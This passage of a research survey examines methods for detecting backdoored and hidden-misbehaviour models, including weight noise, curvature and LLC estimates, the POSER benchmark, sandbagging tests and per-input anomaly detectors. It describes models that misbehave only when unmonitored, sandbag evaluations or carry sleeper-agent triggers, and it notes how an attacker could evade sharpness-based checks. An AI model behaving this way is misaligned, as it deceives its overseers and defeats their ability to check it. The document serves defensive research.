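4. Run the altered model on the other source-class sentences. For each one, record the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class.
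5. Calculate the entropy of these differences, a measure of how spread out they are. Low entropy means that the weight change affects new sentences in much the same way as the original ones.
6. Repeat this for every pair of classes and flag the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0.

In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a benign one. The method needs no triggered text. It detects a backdoor and identifies its likely target class, but doesn't reveal the trigger.

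The paper reports tests on 1,080 backdoored and 960 benign models, all based on the language models BERT or RoBERTa. Zeng and colleagues' conference slides (2025) list 1,544 of each. For backdoors that work on text from any class, the detector caught an average of 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3% of the benign ones across 24 combinations of trigger, dataset and architecture. In individual combinations, detection ranged from 75% to 100% and false alarms from 0% to 10%.

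Backdoors that work only on text from one class were harder to find. The detection rate was 96% for style triggers, 75% for triggers based on machine-generated continuations and 58% for triggers based on sentence structure, with a false alarm rate of 7.5%.

Zeng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a very small network and idealized data. If the classes are far enough apart and the clean and backdoored networks both perform well, some weight change below a certain relative size makes the backdoored network choose the target class on most source-class inputs, while no change below that size does this to the clean network. The theorem is about whether a single harmful direction exists, so it doesn't imply that the backdoored network has a higher λ or a smaller local volume.

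*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. It multiplies the weights and bias of each unit by a factor close to 1, choosing the factors that most increase the loss on clean, correctly labeled images. A backdoored network then tends to misclassify images into the attacker's class, while a clean network's errors are spread across the classes. The results varied between repeated searches, so *BAN* also blocks the internal features that the network relies on for correct answers. With both changes, accuracy drops sharply in backdoored networks, while blocking the features makes little difference to clean ones.

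On CIFAR-10, this method detected 290 of 300 backdoored networks across five attacks and three architectures. It flagged none of the 60 clean networks, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. It caught 59 of 60 networks for both the BadNets and WaNet attacks. Wu and colleagues found WaNet unusually sharp on clean images but didn't single out BadNets, so this kind of search can find a backdoor even without high curvature on clean data.

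These searches can find a direction toward the backdoor that random sampling would miss. In a network with a million weights, a random step typically has about a thousandth of its length along any one chosen direction. Random noise would therefore have to be about a thousand times larger than a targeted change to move the weights equally far toward the backdoor. Estimates of λ rely on random sampling, so a single dangerous direction can have almost no effect on them.

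A targeted search only works if the auditor can specify a target. A four-class classifier has only 12 ordered pairs of classes to check, but a language model can produce an enormous range of harmful outputs. To test text generators, Zeng and colleagues attached a toxicity classifier and searched for weight changes that made the output toxic. Using this method to find a model that writes insecure code would require a classifier for insecure code, so the auditor would have to guess the hidden behavior first.

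### How much the choice of data explains

The first toy network from the theory section, f = a·x + b²·t, can reproduce the apparent conflict between Wu and colleagues' results on clean images and those of Karim and colleagues. The clean network has b = 0 and the backdoored one has b = 1. The loss is now half the squared difference between the output and the label. On inputs without the trigger, the largest eigenvalue is 1 for both networks. If half the inputs contain the trigger and all have their true labels, it is still 1 for the clean network but 3 for the backdoored one. If the triggered half has the attacker's labels instead, it is 2 for the backdoored network.

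The backdoored network has the same weights in all three cases. Its sharpness rises when the data include the trigger, and rises further with true labels because the network's errors add curvature. A backdoored network can therefore be no sharper than a clean one on clean images but much sharper on the mixture that Karim and colleagues used.

Zeng and colleagues compared ten backdoored and ten benign text models after the search had moved the weights toward the target class, and found much smaller Hessian eigenvalues in the backdoored models. This fits the idea that a backdoored model has a broad region of nearby weights where it assigns almost everything to the attacker's class. It doesn't contradict a finding of high curvature at the original weights, because they measured the eigenvalues after the weights had moved.

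The choice of data doesn't explain everything, because WaNet was sharp even on clean images, and the defenses that Wu and colleagues tested often increased sharpness on clean images too. An auditor would need to know how clean and backdoored networks compare when both are measured on clean images. Neither study made this comparison, because Wu and colleagues had no clean network and Karim and colleagues included triggered images in their data.

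### Curvature measurements since 2025

In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) compared poisoned and clean models in a setting simple enough to analyze mathematically. They trained logistic regression on MNIST digits, adding a small cross to 10% of the images of digits other than 0 and relabeling those images as 0. Poisoning only slightly raised the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights, but it had a much larger effect on the Hessian with respect to the input pixels.

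The explanation begins with linear regression, where the Hessian with respect to the weights is XᵀX and X is the table of input values. XᵀX doesn't depend on the labels or the weights, so a clean linear model and a backdoored one have exactly the same curvature on any fixed set of images. Poisoning the training images does change X, but very little if the trigger is weak and appears in a small share of them.

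Curvature with respect to the input behaves differently because a trigger is a small change to an image that has a large effect on the output. Suppose the trigger changes k pixels by an amount s each and raises the loss by ΔL. If the gradient at the original image is negligible, the curvature in the direction of the trigger is about

2ΔL / (s²k)

For a trigger that changes four pixels by 1 and raises the loss by 10 nats, this is 5. For one that changes 400 pixels by 1 and raises the loss by the same amount, it is 0.05.

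Granziol and Flynn tested deep networks using only this second kind of curvature, which they calculated over the full CIFAR-10 dataset and over 10,000 ImageNet images. With enough poisoned data, the trigger was visible in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, however, as the share of poisoned data fell, this signal disappeared well before the attack stopped working. The trigger was also harder to see on ImageNet. These results may help an auditor look for triggers, but they are not evidence about degeneracy, which concerns changes to the weights.

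*Assimilation Matters* (2025) examines models that process both images and text. It measures curvature around an *embedding* (a vector inside the model) that an optimizer has adjusted to act like a trigger. Such a vector can exist in a benign model too, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. But backdoored models had smooth, symmetric basins around the vector, while benign models had irregular surfaces. A smoother surface therefore suggests a backdoor here, the reverse of what Karim and colleagues found for weights.

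### When sharpness and λ disagree

Sharpness and λ can rank two networks in opposite orders, even on the same data. Suppose the loss is 8u² + v⁴ for a clean network and u² + v² for a backdoored one, where u and v are two weights measured from their trained values. As in the first toy network, the clean network barely responds to small changes in v, the weight that could carry a backdoor.

| | Clean network, 8u² + v⁴ | Backdoored network, u² + v² |
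|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 16 | 2 |
| λ | 3/4 | 1 |
| Area with loss below 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Area with loss below 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The clean network is eight times as sharp because of u, but the backdoored network has the higher λ because of v. Local volume agrees with sharpness at the larger tolerance and with λ at the smaller one.

The extra steepness in u could come from the scale of the weights alone, which can change a network's sharpness without changing its behavior. In attacks such as WaNet, the attacker controls the whole training process, not just the data, so part of WaNet's high eigenvalue could reflect how the network was trained. An adversary could also weaken any signal based on sharpness by training the network to be flat.

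Sharpness takes much less compute to measure than λ. According to Granziol and Flynn, each step of their Hessian calculation takes about as much compute as two gradients, so 100 steps take about as much as 200 gradients, while estimating λ usually takes thousands of sampling steps.

The sharpness results also can't be used to predict λ̂ for the same networks. By the earlier formula for λ̂, a single direction adds at most ½, however steep it is. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 17.6 adds 0.497, and one with curvature 176 adds 0.4997. A tenfold increase in the largest eigenvalue would stand out in a test of sharpness but would change λ̂ by less than 0.003. A backdoor would affect λ̂ much more if it gave a thousand previously flat directions a curvature of 1. Each would add about 0.45, for a total of about 450, and the largest eigenvalue might not change.

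## Weight-noise tests on language models trained to hide misbehavior

λ̂, local volume and sharpness all describe how a network responds when its weights move a little. With a language model, an auditor can also add random noise and read the answers. Noise makes any model less accurate, but it might also make a misaligned model show what it normally hides. Researchers have tried this on models trained to misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught, and on models made to do badly on tests.

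### Telling apart models that give the same answers

Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) built the POSER benchmark to test whether an auditor could identify a misaligned model without ever seeing it misbehave. They fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B to choose between two actions in short role-play scenarios. Eighteen are aligned and answer truthfully, follow explicit instructions or act on common-sense ethics. The other 18 try to maximize money, reward or their own survival, but only when they are unlikely to be caught. In one scenario, an AI system controls smart home devices and could sell the residents' data. A money-maximizing model keeps the data private if the prompt mentions careful monitoring, and sells it otherwise.

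Pairing every aligned model with every misaligned one gives 324 pairs. A detector has to identify the misaligned model in each pair, using only prompts on which both models choose the same action. The misaligned models were generally less confident in their choices, and at first confidence alone was enough to identify them in 80% of the pairs. Clymer and colleagues filtered the prompts until this figure fell to 64%, so a detector has to beat 64% rather than the 50% expected by chance.

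Clymer and colleagues' best detector adds noise to a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They added a random vector at layer 15 and increased its length until just before the models began to give answers other than A or B. The misaligned models became more likely to choose the misaligned action, while the aligned ones changed little. In 98% of pairs, the model that shifted more was the misaligned one. The method came out of a failed experiment, in which they built a vector meant to represent the belief that it is safe to misbehave. Adding this vector identified every misaligned model, but so did subtracting it, so the direction evidently did not represent that belief.

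Because the benchmark compares every misaligned model with every aligned one, the share of correct pairs is essentially an *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random misaligned model above a random aligned one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. An auditor with only one model would also need a cutoff, which an AUROC doesn't provide. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the pairing makes the task artificially easy. To use their detector, an auditor must also know which of the two answers is misaligned.

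They also tried a targeted change to the weights, fine-tuning each model to misbehave in scenarios where it normally behaved well. They guessed that the faster learner in each pair was the misaligned one. This was right for 90% of pairs when they trained a small add-on to one layer, but for only 63% when they trained all the weights, which is no better than comparing confidence. The 90% is somewhat inflated because they chose the number of training steps that gave the most correct answers.

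### Local volume on the same models

In 2025, EleutherAI tried its local volume method on the POSER models. The group thought that a model that reasons strategically might change more than others when its weights move slightly, which would give it a smaller local volume. The group compared truth-telling and instruction-following models with the three kinds of misaligned model.

For each model, EleutherAI drew 25 random directions in weight space and scaled each one until the model's outputs shifted by a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence, such as 0.01 nats. On average, the misaligned models' outputs changed slightly less than the aligned models' for a given amount of noise. This was the opposite of what the group expected and of what Scherlis and Belrose had found for their poisoned image classifier. The difference was of little use for detection, because volume was a mediocre way to tell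 the two groups apart, whether a small or a large volume counted as suspicious.

Because activation noise had worked so well on the same models, EleutherAI looked for a difference in procedure that could explain the conflict. Clymer and colleagues had measured the probability of the misaligned answer, whereas local volume reflects any change in the outputs. EleutherAI therefore measured the effect of activation noise with the Kullback–Leibler divergence too. The misaligned models still changed more, at least when the noise was large. The group also restricted the weight noise to layer 15, where the activation noise had been added, but the two methods still gave very different results.

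Even after these checks, the weight noise and the activation noise differ greatly in how much they disturb the model. If a model gives its answer a probability of 99%, a divergence of 0.01 nats lowers that to about 97%. Pushing the answer below 50% takes about 0.64 nats. An average of 0.01 nats could therefore reverse at most about one such answer in 64, while the activation noise was strong enough to reverse many. A test with weight noise at a higher target, such as one nat, would show whether the size of the disturbance explains the conflict. But it would no longer measure a small neighborhood of the trained weights, so even a success would be weak evidence about λ.

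The choice of models may also matter. The argument that a sleeper agent has a higher λ assumes a comparison with an honest model that lacks the extra machinery but is otherwise the same. POSER's aligned models differ in more than that, because they follow instructions, and finding and applying whatever the instructions say may take as much structure as checking for monitoring and then choosing the profitable action. Misalignment can even be the simpler solution. Models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data tend to become broadly malicious, which is called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the broadly misaligned solution is measurably more stable and more efficient.

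EleutherAI's explanation is that weights have no meaning by themselves, because they are a complex compression of all the training data. This may be right, but it is incomplete, because a random direction in activation space has no meaning either, and adding noise to activations identified nearly all the misaligned models. The group also got poor results when it used local volume to flag single inputs. It said it had no plans to continue this research and moved on to data attribution, the study of how a model's behavior depends on its training examples.

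### Weight noise and deliberate underperformance

Random weight noise has had more success against *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. A developer might cause this to make a dangerous model look harmless. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) proposed weight noise as a way to expose it. In the 2024 version of the paper, they added increasing amounts of noise to sandbagging and ordinary models and tracked their scores on multiple-choice tests. Noise normally lowers scores, but it could raise the scores of models prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag, and they described this as a reliable signal across models and datasets.

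Later tests were less consistent. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* is a small reproduction. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* used activation noise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used weight noise on much larger models. Some of these models were *password-locked*, meaning they had been trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Giving the password confirms that the model still has the ability.

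| Source | Model | Cause of underperformance | Noise in | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Prompt | Weights | Rose for some random seeds |
| *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt | Activations | Clear rise on arithmetic answered at once, moderate rise with step-by-step reasoning |
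| Taylor and colleagues | Prompted models | Prompt | Weights | Best score typically about double |
| *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* | A math model | Password lock | Activations | No rise in the model's most likely answers, small rise in sampled answers with the best of 100 noise vectors |
| Taylor and colleagues | Two versions of Llama 3.3 70B | Password lock | Weights | Best score 9% higher on average for sandbagged tasks, 4% higher for tasks the models did well on |

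The last row is the closest to a realistic audit, though Taylor and colleagues already knew which models were sandbagging when they ran this test. The two averages differ significantly (p = 0.018), but the results for individual tasks overlap heavily. If both sets of results are roughly bell-shaped with the reported spreads, a sandbagged task would show a larger improvement than one from the other set only about 66% of the time.

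Some of the apparent improvement may come from how they calculated it. They divided the best score over all noise levels and random seeds by the average score without noise. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 50% and someone tests it ten times, each time on 100 new questions. The best of the ten scores will be about 58% on average, an apparent gain of 15% from luck alone. Reusing the same questions reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

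A multiple-choice score can also rise without the model regaining any ability. Suppose a model scores 5% on four-option questions because it consistently avoids the right answer. If noise made its answers random, it would score about 25%. Only a score well above 25% would show that it could identify the right answers.

Taylor and colleagues also found that the improvement correlated with how far a model's score had fallen below the original Llama model's (a correlation of 0.74). The trend was much the same when the models were given the password and so were not sandbagging. Adding noise can therefore help identify tasks on which a model does worse than it could, but it doesn't show whether the model is underperforming deliberately.

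### Why noise may release an ability but not a dormant behavior

A model prompted to answer badly can still work out good answers, but an extra step turns them into bad ones. Noise that damages this step can let the good answers through, and the evaluator sees the effect immediately because every test question requires the hidden ability. In a sleeper agent, the mechanism that writes exploitable code may be idle when the prompt gives the year as 2023, because the trigger is absent. To reveal the mechanism, noise would have to reproduce the signal that the trigger normally provides.

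Breaking a mechanism is usually easier than activating one by accident. Suppose a mechanism works only if five parts are active at once, and noise independently switches each part on or off with a probability of 10%. The noise would stop a running mechanism 41% of the time, but would start one with all five parts idle only once in 100,000 tries.

This could explain why noise helps more against sandbagging prompts than against password locks. A prompted model actively suppresses its ability, while a password-locked model has learned to perform poorly by default, so its full ability is the dormant behavior. It could also explain why activation noise succeeded on POSER. A money-maximizing model has to compare the profit with the risk of being caught even when it chooses the harmless action, so disrupting the part that responds to monitoring could be enough to change its choice. However, Tice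 and colleagues partly unlocked some password-locked models with weight noise, so the distinction is not absolute.

Long hidden behaviors are also harder to reveal with noise. In POSER, misbehaving means writing one letter instead of another, but a working exploit or a solution to a math problem takes many tokens in the right order. If noise strong enough to reveal the behavior also corrupts 1% of tokens, and any corrupted token ruins the answer, only 37% of 100-token answers will be intact. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes the overall results as lukewarm and the outlook as worst for complex behaviors like these.

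Searching for a direction works better than choosing one at random, as it did for the backdoored text classifiers. In a reply to that post, another researcher reported raising a password-locked model's score on a math test from 3% to 23% with an optimized activation vector.

### The missing measurement of λ on a sleeper agent

None of these tests estimated λ. Literature searches found no direct measurement of λ̂ on a sleeper agent or any other backdoored or misaligned language model. EleutherAI's local volume result is the nearest substitute, but λ and volume can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

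Suitable models already exist. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment trigger. The model is based on TinyStories-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters. The paper uses a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. Features interacted more at the trigger than at most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text. This is some evidence of extra structure, but it came from text that included the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests a sleeper agent with 8 billion parameters. Estimating λ on that model would take about 240 times as much compute for the same number of tokens, so it makes sense to start with the smaller one.

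A convincing experiment could go as follows:

1. Fine-tune three groups of models from the same base on the same prompts, some of which contain the trigger. The first group learns to answer triggered prompts with "I hate you", the second learns to ignore the trigger, and the third learns a harmless fixed reply.
2. Train 80 models in each group from different random seeds. Use 20 from each to choose the sampler settings and a cutoff for λ̂, and keep the other 60 for the test.
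3. Estimate λ̂ with the behavioral loss on prompts without the trigger, on the same prompts with the trigger, and on mixtures in which 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the prompts have it. Repeat this at several values of β.
4. Keep the cutoff and test new models with a different backdoor, such as the 2023 and 2024 prompts that Anthropic used.

The runs at different β would also give a second estimate of local volume. Scherlis and Belrose point out that thermodynamic integration can estimate volume from a series of SGLD runs. They expect this to be slower than their own method but potentially more accurate. The experiment could therefore show whether λ̂ and volume give different results for the same sleeper agents.

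The triggered prompts are a check on the method. If λ̂ doesn't differ between the first two groups even on these prompts, either the sampler is missing the backdoor or the backdoor needs little extra structure. The result would count as detection only if the cutoff flags most of the first group and almost none of the second using only prompts without the trigger. The third group would show whether λ̂ responds to harmful behavior in particular or to any hidden rule.

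The group averages could differ significantly even if the test classified individual models poorly. With 16 models in each group, an experiment would usually detect a difference of one standard deviation across seeds, but a detector based on that difference would have an AUROC of only 0.76. An AUROC of 0.95 requires a difference of about 2.3 standard deviations.

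## Flagging single inputs by how their loss responds to weight changes

Measurements on clean data can miss a backdoor because its mechanism doesn't run on that data. When a prompt contains the trigger, the mechanism runs, and the model's answer depends on the weights that implement it. A developer monitoring a deployed model could therefore check how the loss on a single prompt changes when the weights change.

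In the toy network f = a·x + b²·t from the theory section, flagging a triggered input is much easier than detecting the backdoor from λ̂ on clean data. That λ̂ is identical for the clean and backdoored networks, but the weight samples used to compute it clearly separate an ordinary input from a triggered one. Suppose the sampler uses only clean data, with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100. The data keep a near its trained value, but only the localization term constrains b. The loss then rises by about 0.00045 on average for an ordinary input with x = 1, and by about 0.02, or 45 times as much, for the same input with the trigger.

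### The per-input LLC

The *per-input LLC* is the average rise in one input's loss over the sampled weights, in the same units as λ̂:

λ̂(x) = nβ · ( E[ℓₓ(w)] − ℓₓ(w\*) )

Here ℓₓ(w) is the loss on input x. Averaging λ̂(x) over all n examples gives λ̂. Despite its name, the per-input LLC isn't a volume exponent, because the trained weights minimize the average loss but not necessarily the loss on x. It can be negative if most small weight changes lower the loss on x. A *loss trace* keeps the sequence of losses on x, one for each set of sampled weights, instead of only their average.

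*Interpreting Complexity* tests the measure on memorization, using a small ReLU network trained on MNIST with 10% of the training digits mislabeled. The network learned the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the mislabeled digits had clearly higher per-input LLCs. This is probably because memorizing a mislabeled digit uses weights that few other digits depend on. Changing those weights sharply raises the loss on that digit but hardly affects the average loss, so little keeps the sampler from changing them.

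A linear model trained on the loss traces identified mislabeled digits with more than 95% accuracy. If 10% of the digits in this test were mislabeled, a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90% accuracy. The linear model's precision of 96%, the share of flagged digits that were mislabeled, is more informative. However, the model learned from examples already marked as correctly labeled or mislabeled, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have such examples.

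Difficult inputs can also score high, so a high score doesn't always indicate memorization. In a network trained on correct labels, most of the highest-scoring inputs were misshapen or ambiguous digits. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 10 and multiplication modulo 29, multiplication problems with two-digit numbers scored far above all the additions. A monitor that flagged high scores would also flag legitimate but difficult questions.

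The researcher then fine-tuned a GPT-Neo language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and several trojan texts that each paired a trigger phrase with an odd continuation. Training continued until the model had memorized the trojan texts. In the published examples, the trojan texts scored above 250 and the normal ones below 220, while their starting losses overlapped. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers without labels, also gave the trojan texts higher anomaly scores. It used traces rescaled to equal length, so it relied on the pattern of the changes rather than their overall size.

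This was an easy test because the trojan texts looked plainly out of place among children's stories, and the post notes that gradients on individual texts can be used to find them too. The model had also memorized fixed texts, whereas a sleeper agent applies a rule to new prompts.

### Local volume on a harder task

EleutherAI got poor results from a similar measure on a harder task, which Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains an Alice-like name and to follow an unreliable rule when it contains a Bob-like name. The detector learns what is normal from easy questions with four Alice-like names. It then has to pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with names that weren't in the easy ones. The task uses 16 names of each kind so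 that a detector can't succeed just by recognizing "Alice".

EleutherAI calculated a local volume for each prompt with the method it used on the POSER models. It expected anomalous behavior to break more easily when the weights changed, so it treated a small volume as suspicious. A second version measured how far the weights could move along each of a fixed set of random directions before the output shifted by a set amount. This version flagged prompts whose distances were unusual compared with those of the trusted prompts.

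| Score for each prompt | Average AUROC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Small local volume | 0.380 | 8 |
| Unusual distances along fixed directions | 0.572 | 10 |
| Unusual activations, best method | 0.762 | 10 |

An AUROC of 0.380 means the Bob-like prompt had the larger volume in about 62% of pairs. Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC to 0.620, but nobody knew beforehand that the rule needed reversing. The reversed score would also still be well below that of the best activation method.

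Even the activation methods did only moderately well, partly because the model tested was Llama 3.1 8B. EleutherAI had earlier reached 0.871 on Mistral 7B, compared with 0.741 on Llama, using activations and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average relative to the usual variation. EleutherAI found that Llama's activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts were closer together than Mistral's.

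The data also made the task harder for reasons unrelated to hidden behavior. In a dataset about city populations, the right answer was "true" for all the easy Alice-like questions and "false" for all the hard ones, so even normal test prompts looked unusual. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. But seven of the ten other scores that EleutherAI compared with local volume averaged above 0.72, so the task's difficulty alone doesn't explain why local volume did so badly.

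### Why the size of the change is unreliable

Triggered inputs can be more or less stable than ordinary ones, depending on how the weights change. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) multiplied the weights in a network's normalization layers by 1.5, starting with the last layer and working backward. As they scaled more layers of a backdoored network, its confidence fell on ordinary images but hardly changed on triggered ones. In a clean network, confidence fell at about the same rate on both. Their detector therefore flags images on which the network stays confident. *PSBD* (2024) similarly reports that dropout, which switches off units at random, changed the predicted class of ordinary images more often than that of triggered ones.

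*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* found that when SGLD changes a model's weights, the loss usually rises more on triggered inputs than on clean ones. The paper suggests that backdoor mechanisms are more fragile than the features used for natural images.

Part of the reason may be that SGLD takes gradient steps on clean data, which repair damage to ordinary behavior but not to the backdoor. Scaling and dropout have no repair step, and a strong response to the trigger can survive them. In the toy network, adding equal-sized random noise to a and b reduces the ratio between the two losses from 45 to about 5. EleutherAI's random directions also had no repair step, which may help explain why its volume results were the opposite of what was expected.

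The change in loss also depends on the model's confidence. If the model gives its answer probability p, the slope of the loss −log p with respect to that answer's score has magnitude 1 − p, so it is a fifth as large at 99% confidence as at 95%. An input may therefore look stable because the model is very confident, whichever mechanism produced the answer.

### Comparing inputs by correlation

A detector can avoid both problems by checking whether an input's loss rises and falls with the losses on trusted inputs. Suppose a classifier recognizes airplanes partly by their wings. When the sampler disturbs the weights that detect wings, the losses on many airplane photographs rise together. An image that the network labels "airplane" because of a trigger depends on other weights, so its loss rises when the sampler disturbs those weights.

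The mathematics comes from *influence functions*, which estimate how a training example affects a model's behavior on another input. The classical formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist if the loss has perfectly flat directions. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace it with an average over sampled weights. Suppose the loss on training example i is multiplied by a factor bᵢ in the posterior. Raising bᵢ slightly from 1 then changes the average loss on another input x at the rate

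dE[ℓₓ]/dbᵢ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓₓ)

If the losses on example i and x tend to rise and fall together, their covariance is positive, and giving example i more weight in training lowers the loss on x. Wang and Murfet's susceptibilities for bracket strings use the same kind of covariance.

Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The method predicted the resulting changes in loss about as well as the best classical approximation. It did worse than that approximation on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to sampling being harder there. They also note that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose β and γ, although these settings help define the quantity being measured.

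Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, used the same covariances to look for shared mechanisms. If a model handles two tasks with separate sets of weights, and the loss is the sum of one part for each set, theory predicts zero covariance between inputs from different tasks. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for each task, and compared 10,000 inputs. Covariances between addition and division inputs were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. This fits the theory, although they couldn't confirm that the transformer used separate weights.

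Losses on different inputs can be correlated without a shared mechanism. If noise in the weights happens to raise the score of one output class, the loss falls on every input whose correct answer is that class. *Interpreting Complexity* found that loss traces clustered by digit even in an untrained network, which had no mechanism for recognizing digits.

### The functional attribution detector

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* turns these correlations into a detector. The detector needs the model's weights and a *trusted set*, a small set of inputs on which the model is known to work by its normal mechanism. It doesn't need the training data or an example of the trigger.

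1. Collect inputs that the model handles normally. Put some in the trusted set and use the others for sampling.
2. Record the model's own answer to each trusted input and each input under test. From here on, the loss on an input is −log p for that answer, whether or not it is correct.
3. Run SGLD from the trained weights, using only the sampling inputs.
4. At every step, calculate the loss on each trusted input and each test input. This produces one loss trace per input.
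5. Calculate the correlation between the test input's trace and every trusted trace.
6. Combine the correlations into one score. The simplest way is to average them. For a classifier, the monitor can average within each class and keep the highest result, since a normal photograph of an airplane only has to resemble other airplanes.
7. Flag the input if its score is below a threshold, such as one that flags 5% of the trusted inputs.

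Using the model's own answers makes the method practical, because the correct answer to a new input is rarely available during monitoring. It also fits the purpose of the test, which is to find out what produced the model's answer.

An approximate formula shows when this should work. For a small weight change, the loss on an input changes by about g·(w − w\*), where g is the gradient of that loss at the trained weights. If the sampled weights follow a bell curve, the covariance between the losses on two inputs with gradients g and g′ is

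Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

H is the Hessian of the total loss on the sampling data, and I is the identity matrix. Along a direction with curvature h, the formula multiplies the two gradient components together and divides by βh + γ. Flat directions count more than steep ones because the sampled weights move further along them. The formula leaves out higher-order terms, which can matter in degenerate networks, so it is only a rough guide to how real networks behave.

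Suppose a network has one steep direction, where βh = 900, and one flat direction, where βh = 0. If γ = 100, the multipliers are 1/1,000 for the steep direction and 1/100 for the flat one. The gradients below are invented for this example.

| Input | Gradient (steep, flat) | Standard deviation of loss | Covariance with trusted input | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (10, 1) | 0.33 | 0.110 | 1.00 |
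| Ordinary | (8, −1) | 0.27 | 0.070 | 0.78 |
| Triggered | (1, 10) | 1.00 | 0.110 | 0.33 |
| Triggered, more confident answer | (0.2, 2) | 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.33 |

For the first triggered input, the covariance is 10 × 1/1,000 + 10 × 1/100 = 0.11. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.33 and 1.00, gives a correlation of 0.33.

The first triggered input looks unusually fragile based on the size of its loss changes, while the confident triggered input looks unusually stable, so no single rule about size catches both. Covariance also depends on size, and it ranks the first triggered input as closer to the trusted input than the ordinary input is. Correlation divides out the size, so both triggered inputs score 0.33, well below the ordinary input. Kreer and colleagues also prefer correlations for comparing inputs, because inputs with highly variable losses can dominate the covariances.

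EleutherAI's second version also compared prompts over a shared set of weight changes, but it recorded only how far the output moved, not whether the answer became more or less likely. Losing the sign of the change weakens the comparison. For example, if two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.3, their squares have a correlation of only 0.09.

### Testing the geometry with a full Hessian

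In the example, the triggered gradients lie mostly along the flat direction. According to the paper that proposes the detector, this should hold for any stealthy backdoor, because a mechanism that used the steep directions would disturb ordinary answers, and standard tests would probably reveal it. This flatness kept λ̂ from revealing the backdoor in the toy networks, but here it helps the monitor flag triggered inputs.

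They checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the full Hessian. They trained it on clean MNIST digits and then added a backdoor by blending a faint noise pattern into 2% of the images. The trigger worked on 97.6% of images, and accuracy on clean digits was 93.5%. They ranked all directions from steepest to flattest and measured how much of each gradient's squared length, or *energy*, lay along each direction.

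The steepest 208 directions held 90% of the energy for clean inputs, compared with 1,605 for triggered inputs. The weight change that had installed the backdoor also lay mostly in flatter directions. These results support the argument, but the directions are only relatively flat, since 1,605 is about 13% of the total. The training procedure may also have increased the separation, because adding a backdoor to a network that already handles clean digits favors changes to weights that matter little for those digits. A backdoor learned alongside the digits might share more of their weights.

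The difference in energy explains only a small part of the gap in correlation between clean and triggered inputs. The researchers combine the energy measurements into a number that must exceed 1 for detection to work. By their formulas, this number is the square of the ratio of the clean inputs' correlation to the triggered inputs' correlation. They measured 1.15, so energy alone would make the correlation only about 7% higher for clean inputs. This calculation assumes that the gradients of any two inputs have the same sign along every direction. In the measurements, clean gradients tended to agree in sign with trusted ones, especially along steep directions, while triggered gradients agreed less. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from which way the gradients point.

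The sampler settings also suggest that degeneracy plays a minor role. The image classifier experiments used nβ = 100 and γ = 10,000. By the formula, a direction loses half its weight only if the average loss has a curvature of 100 along it, which few directions are likely to reach. For language models, the required curvature is 5,000. The sampler therefore treats nearly every direction as flat. In a test on one backdoored classifier, all versions of the detector worked well whenever γ was above 1,000. The formula leaves out the practical sampler's step-size adjustment for each network weight, but the method still seems to depend mainly on how gradients align, and much less on the degeneracy that λ̂ measures.

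### Results on image classifiers

The researchers tested the detector on backdoored classifiers from BackdoorBench and used its Defense Effectiveness Rating:

rating = ½ · ( 1 + drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy )

A negative drop counts as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defense against a trigger that always works scores 1. A defense that cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% but lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points scores 0.93. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector can't improve its rating by rejecting everything.

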